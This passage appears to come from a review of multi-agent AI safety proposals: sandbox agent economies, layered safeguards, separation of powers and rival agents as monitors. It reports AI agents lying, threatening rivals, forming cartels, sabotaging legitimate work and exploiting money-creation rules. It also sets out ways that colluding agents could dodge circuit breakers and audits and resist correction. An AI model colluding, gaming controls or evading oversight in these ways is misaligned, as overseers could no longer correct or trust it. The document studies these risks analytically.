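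One argument for this hypothesis is that a cheap specialist is often good enough, so companies have little reason to pay for the most powerful model on every task. Tomašev and colleagues also pointed to gaps in single models' abilities and their trouble with long tasks. Single models have since become much better at long tasks, which weakens that part of the argument. If the hypothesis is right, people may not notice when such a network becomes generally capable, because no developer will have built it or tested it as a whole.

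Tomašev and colleagues see an advantage in this arrangement too. The inside of a large model is hard to read, but people can record, slow or block the messages and payments that pass between agents. This assumes that the important steps happen where people can see them. That assumption may not hold, because in the two models that He and Wu trained with a bypass, the messages on the shared channel had almost no effect on the models' answers.

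*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that agents trade inside a sandbox economy, a set of digital markets partly separated from the human economy. A completely sealed sandbox would be useless because its agents could do nothing for anyone outside, but a very open one could let a crisis spread, much as automated trading is thought to have caused the sudden stock-market crash of May 2010. The researchers expect a large, open agent economy to arise by accident unless people coordinate to design something else.

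*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes four layers of protection: market rules, minimum safety standards for each agent, continuous monitoring, and outside regulation such as liability law and insurance. Several of the measures are directly relevant to correcting and stopping agents. Each agent would have a permanent identity tied to a legal owner. Agents would pay a deposit before taking on risky work and lose it if they caused harm. Circuit breakers would slow or halt trading when activity rose suddenly. Operators would track every task one agent passes to another, so that halting the first agent could also halt the delegated work.

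The layers protect well only if they mostly fail on different occasions, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose each of the four catches 90 per cent of harmful actions. If their failures are independent, only 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000, gets past them all. If all four miss the same 5 per cent of harmful actions, at least 500 times as many get through. Such shared failures are likely if the same language model runs several of the layers.

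Nobody has tested the whole sandbox economy proposal, and many of its parts don't exist yet. The closest evidence comes from small markets inside single programs, such as Baum and Durdanovic's, where subagents exploited any rule that let them create money. A sandbox economy would face the same problem, but with agents that can plan.

Collusion could defeat many of these measures. Agents could trade in circles to give one another good reputations, or keep their activity just below the level that triggers a circuit breaker. Tomašev and colleagues suggest searching the records for suspicious patterns and keeping the triggers secret. But agents can also collude without exchanging messages, as Anthropic's sellers did when they matched public prices, and this leaves no agreement in the records. The market also needs some central administration, and a company or group of agents that captured it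 could switch off the protections.

### Separate powers

In many team designs, the same agent plans a task, carries it out and judges the result. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes dividing these powers among three branches, as a constitution does. One sets the rules and limits of a task, another carries it out, and a third checks the result before anyone can use it. Software contracts on a blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter, would enforce the separation.

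The design addresses the risk that an agent judging its own work can approve its own mistakes, but it assumes that the branches are independent in practice. The software teams in the study by Shen and colleagues already had separate coders and reviewers, but the reviewers tended to run existing tests and approve the work. If one model fills all the branches, the judge may miss the same problem as the agent it judges. If the branches collude, the separation does harm, because people will trust a result that seems to have passed an independent check.

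Ruan illustrates the proposal with a design for international payments but doesn't report testing whether it prevents harm. Ruan works for the NetX Foundation, and the design relies on a NetX digital token, so an independent test would be especially useful.

### Rivals that watch one another

Another hope is that agents with opposing interests will expose one another's misconduct, as rival companies or political parties sometimes do. This requires a rival to notice the misconduct, gain by reporting it, and have no better option.

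Agents built on similar models may make the same errors. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) cites a study in which three agents that sorted cases by urgency made errors together about 3.5 times as often as independent agents would have, and 57 per cent of errors occurred when the agents agreed. Anderson recommends running monitors on a different model from the agents they watch, ideally one from a different family.

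The gains from silence can also outweigh the reward for reporting. Suppose two agents can both cheat in every round and each gains *g* per round as long as neither reports the other. Reporting earns a single reward *b* and ends the cheating. If *γ* is the discount factor, silence is worth

*g* + *γg* + *γ*²*g* + … = *g* / (1 − *γ*).

With *g* = 1 and *γ* = 0.9, silence is worth 10, so a reward of 5 won't persuade either agent to report. With *γ* = 0.5, silence is worth only 2, and the same reward is enough. Agents that expect to work together for a long time therefore have more reason to collude. An operator could counter this by changing the pairs often, which would make silence less valuable.

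Researchers have not directly tested whether rival agents make a system safer, but related experiments give reasons for caution. When Anthropic gave copies of a model conflicting programming jobs, the copies tried to stop one another by sabotaging legitimate work. Rival agents have a reason to block anything that gets in their way, whether or not it is harmful.

Rivals may also find that they gain more by cooperating against everyone else. Anderson describes an example from Vending Bench Arena, a simulated contest between businesses. After Anthropic had trained Claude to do business tasks and to resist hostile agents, it lied, threatened its rivals, refused to pay refunds and formed illegal cartels with other agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8. Anderson also fears that training agents to resist manipulation by other agents could make them hold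 more firmly to their current goals, which would make them harder for people to correct.
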